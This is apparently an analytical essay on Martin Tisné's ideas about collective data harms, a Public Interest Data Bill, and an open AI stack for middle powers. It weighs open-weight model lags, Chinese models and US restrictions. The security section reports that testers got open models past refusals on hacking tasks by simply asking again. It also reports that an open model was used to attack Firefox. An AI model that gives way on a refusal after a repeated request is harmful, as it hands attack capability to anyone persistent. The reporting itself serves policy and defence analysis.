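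Tisné developed the argument in *The Data Delusion* (2020), where he compared data to carbon dioxide. A person suffers far more from everyone else's emissions than from their own, and cannot escape climate change by giving up their car. Similarly, someone who leaves Facebook remains easy to profile if their friends and neighbours stay. The comparison is limited because cutting emissions helps almost everyone, while cutting the amount of data people share would also hold back medical research. The remedy therefore has to depend on how organisations use data.

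Tisné believes the law has not caught up with the market. He put Facebook's 2018 income at about $10 per daily user, too little for most people to show a serious loss. Yet the company made a net $22 billion that year by analysing its users together.

He divides the harm that data can do into three kinds:

- An individual harm comes from data about the person who suffers it, as when an employer rejects an applicant because of their age. Existing law covers this fairly well.
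- An inferred harm comes from a guess about someone, based on other people's data.
- An optimised harm is a side effect of the goal that engineers set for a system. Tisné's example is YouTube, whose recommendations led viewers to more extreme material and could also affect people who never used the site.

Tisné gives an example of an inferred harm. Researchers used photographs that people had posted on an American dating site to develop algorithms for guessing sexuality from a face. If police in a country where homosexuality is a crime ran such an algorithm on a photograph of a man who had never joined the site, they could arrest him on its guess, even if the guess was wrong. Staying off the site would not have protected him, because the algorithm learned from other people's faces. The people who posted the original photographs might have suffered no harm, so they would have little to sue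 over.

These are collective data harms, which reach people through data about others, regardless of what the people harmed agreed to. But Tisné goes too far when he writes that machine learning makes individual refusal "meaningless". Tennison (2024) explains in *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights* that under European-style data protection law, people keep their rights over data about themselves even when an organisation combines that data with data about others. Refusal can also work when a whole group refuses. If an Indigenous community withholds all its recordings, developers have much less to learn from. The consent checkpoints in Current AI's grants can therefore protect a community better than a cookie notice protects a single internet user.

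### The Public Interest Data Bill

Tisné's remedy is a Public Interest Data Bill that covers transparency, public participation and sanctions. Firms and governments would have to open the data and source code behind high-risk algorithms, and publish assessments of the algorithms' effects on groups before using them. The public would have a say before an organisation introduced such a system, and could demand that those in charge justify their decisions. Regulators would get the power and money to punish violations. Tisné noted that half of Europe's data protection authorities had five or fewer technical experts, although the authorities could fine a company up to 4% of its annual turnover.

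The bill would cover more than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Tisné says the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only if the decision is fully automated, uses personal data and has a significant effect. His bill would also cover partly automated decisions, data that does not identify anyone, and small changes to an algorithm that add up to a large effect. Organisations could make requests on behalf of a group.

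Jeni Tennison, who founded the campaign Connected by Data, looked at whether existing law already does this. She had the law firm AWO analyse three imaginary British cases in which an algorithm harms people without using any data about them.

In one scenario, London's police use anonymous crime statistics to plan patrols, and stop and search more people in neighbourhoods with many ethnic minority residents. The police would have to consider the effect on equality but could lawfully go ahead. Residents would have three months to bring a legal challenge, would need at least £20,000 to £30,000, and would receive no damages if they won. They might never hear of the system, because the police can refuse freedom of information requests about patrols.

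Passengers would be much better placed if a train company's algorithm charged excessive fares. Under competition law, one passenger can bring a claim for everyone affected who doesn't opt out, and the prospect of large damages attracts investors who pay the legal costs. Britain therefore already has a workable form of collective claim, which lawmakers could extend to other harms from data and AI.

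Tennison considers it highly feasible to give affected communities a right to be consulted when an organisation assesses a system's impact. She rates community control over data as much less feasible, partly because the community is hard to define. Tisné's bill falls somewhere between the two, since he wants the public to have more influence than a consultation that officials can ignore.

The legal scholar Asaf Lubin has warned that collective rights could produce "unjust collectives", in which a majority overrides a minority. Tennison replies that most data systems already work best for the majority, and that minorities need collective rights most. That is a good reason to create such rights, but she leaves the question of who would speak for a minority to the lawmakers who would design the rights.

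Valente and Brito Cruz, of the Brazilian research centre InternetLab, welcomed the proposal and noted that Brazil already protects "collective and diffuse interests" in environmental and consumer law. They worried about the phrase "public interest" because officials have discretion in interpreting such an open term, and some governments are prone to capture by business. The Paris Charter's signatories later left the same term undefined.

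### One open stack for the middle powers

Tisné set out his view of AI sovereignty in *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), an essay for the journal Grand Continent. He wrote that no country except the United States and China can hope to control its whole AI stack, from chips to applications. He argued that other countries should not want to, because the cost would be far too high. Instead, he wrote, they should build one open stack together and adapt it to their own languages, histories and needs.

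He defines open AI as models that are freely available to use, study, modify and share. He defines sovereignty as resilience, meaning that a country has enough alternatives, even if it owns few of them, that a few foreign companies can't decide what AI it uses. He therefore advises governments to decide, for each layer of the AI stack, what they must develop at home, what they can share, and where they are better off depending on a foreign supplier. The approach draws on the example of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members stayed out of the Cold War blocs. He had told Kahn a year earlier that countries other than the United States and China are "more in the same boat" than they think.

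The plan depends on his claim that data are scarcer than computing power. Tisné argues that chips have improved steadily, with performance for the same price doubling about every two years, while methods of sharing sensitive data have barely advanced. His main example is breast cancer. He expects that models would need records of how patients responded to treatment, and probably their genetic data, to find a cure. Patients will share these only if they trust that nobody will use them to set insurance premiums or refuse a mortgage, and building a new data centre does not create that trust.

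The medical case for open AI needs the kind of collective protection Tisné proposed in 2020. A woman who shares her genetic data also reveals something about her sisters and daughters, who may not have agreed, so by his own reasoning her consent is not enough. He suggests data trusts, in which trustees manage data for a group, but admits that few if any have reached a useful scale.

Computing power still matters, and Macron promised access to it in his launch statement for Current AI. Estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, give Tisné's case some support. In January 2026, five months after OpenAI released GPT-5, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came close to GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's general index. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about a tenth of the computing power used for GPT-5, although it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. Moonshot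 still needed a great deal of computing power, and a public service with millions of users would need more every day to answer them.

Tisné's preference for smaller models has better support. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A hospital could run such a model on its own machines and keep patient records on site.

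### Are models becoming commodities?

Tisné wrote in February 2026 that, except at the frontier, models of similar ability were well on the way to becoming commodities that buyers can treat as interchangeable. He thought the product around the model mattered more than the model itself for most public uses.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is a reasonable test of the case for a shared open stack, which depends on open models being good enough. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model about three months behind in early December.

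The gap has generally been wider in cybersecurity. In July, the UK AI Security Institute measured it on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar result from Epoch AI's index.

| Source | Ability | Time of comparison | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
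| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Open models are also cheaper. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best one trailed the closed leader by three points on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla campaigns for openness and helped build Alpha Chat, but independent analysts reached a similar view. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that two Chinese open models could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had made Anthropic so much money.

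Tisné is therefore mostly right about everyday public services. A clinic can summarise patients' letters with a model that is a few months old, though a bank defending itself against hackers who use the newest models needs something more recent. A general score is also a poor guide to how well a model works in a language with few speakers, where good local data may matter more than a few months of progress.

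The true gap could be larger than these figures suggest. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that leading companies do not always release their best systems. The gap could also widen. *Dependence Day?*, a paper on the website of France's council for AI and digital affairs, says that Chinese laboratories almost certainly caught up partly through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic built its Fable 5 model to resist this. If other companies do the same, open developers may find it harder to keep up.

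### Chinese models and American restrictions

The best open models come largely from China, which is awkward for a stack meant to be independent of both superpowers. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. A timeline of important open-weight models in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) has four entries from February to August 2026, all Chinese, and no European model since December 2023. Amazon's Ergo, the American alternative that Raschka highlights, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far behind as the leading Chinese model.

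Tisné could reply that resilience does not depend on where a model was made. Once a government has downloaded a model, its developer cannot change that copy or take it away, a benefit that AISI also recognises. This is a strong answer for the copy a country already has, but the country may not get the next version. If Z.ai or Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, the shared stack would slowly fall behind.

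Most open-weight models also fall short of Tisné's definition, because outsiders cannot fully study them. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data details required by the standard definition of open source AI. Without those details, other countries can adapt a model but cannot rebuild it or properly check what its developers taught it. Apertus, the fully open Swiss model behind Alpha Chat, fits the idea of a non-aligned stack much better.

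Tisné's best evidence that dependence is dangerous comes from American restrictions. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to a group of mainly American companies and government agencies. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that European banks and governments could not use it to test their defences. According to CPO Magazine, Anthropic extended access in early June to 150 more organisations in about 15 countries, including the EU's cybersecurity agency.

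A much broader cut-off came later that month, when the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. It restored Mythos 5 to a small approved group on 30 June and Fable 5 to the public the next day. Fortune (2026) reported alarm among politicians around the world and noted that the EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its technology.

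Europe's own choices may have contributed to its exclusion from Mythos. CEPA, an American think tank, argued that Anthropic could avoid obligations under the EU's AI Act by keeping the model in a closed preview, though the think tank also blamed Washington's falling trust in its allies.

These events support Tisné's diagnosis more than his remedy. A ministry with an open model on its own servers could have kept working through the June cut-off, which is what he means by resilience. But it would still have lacked the most advanced hacking tools, which shared data could not have supplied. To get those tools, middle powers need agreements with American companies and the US government, or a frontier developer of their own. Tisné accepts that some dependence is unavoidable, but his essay offers little guidance on managing it.

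### The security objection

Strong open models also help attackers, because developers cannot recall the models or keep their safeguards in place. AISI found that the safeguards of recent open models barely hindered its hacking tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers could usually get it to comply by asking again.

The short lag that helps Tisné's case on commodities makes this problem worse. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can get similar abilities without safeguards. The lag was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, but had shrunk to 4 to 7 months by July 2026. In October, Epoch AI reported that its researchers had used an open model, GLM-5.3, to attack six releases of the Firefox browser. They worked from security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users, and each attack cost about $1,000.

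Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, answers that defenders benefit too. His company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach by OpenAI's systems, and he says that tools that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

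Tisné's essay does not discuss misuse. His preference for small, specialised models reduces the risk, since a model for translating Hausa or reading mammograms is of little use to a hacker. But a small general-purpose model can still be dangerous. If models that run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year, they will also gain some of the hacking skills that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.
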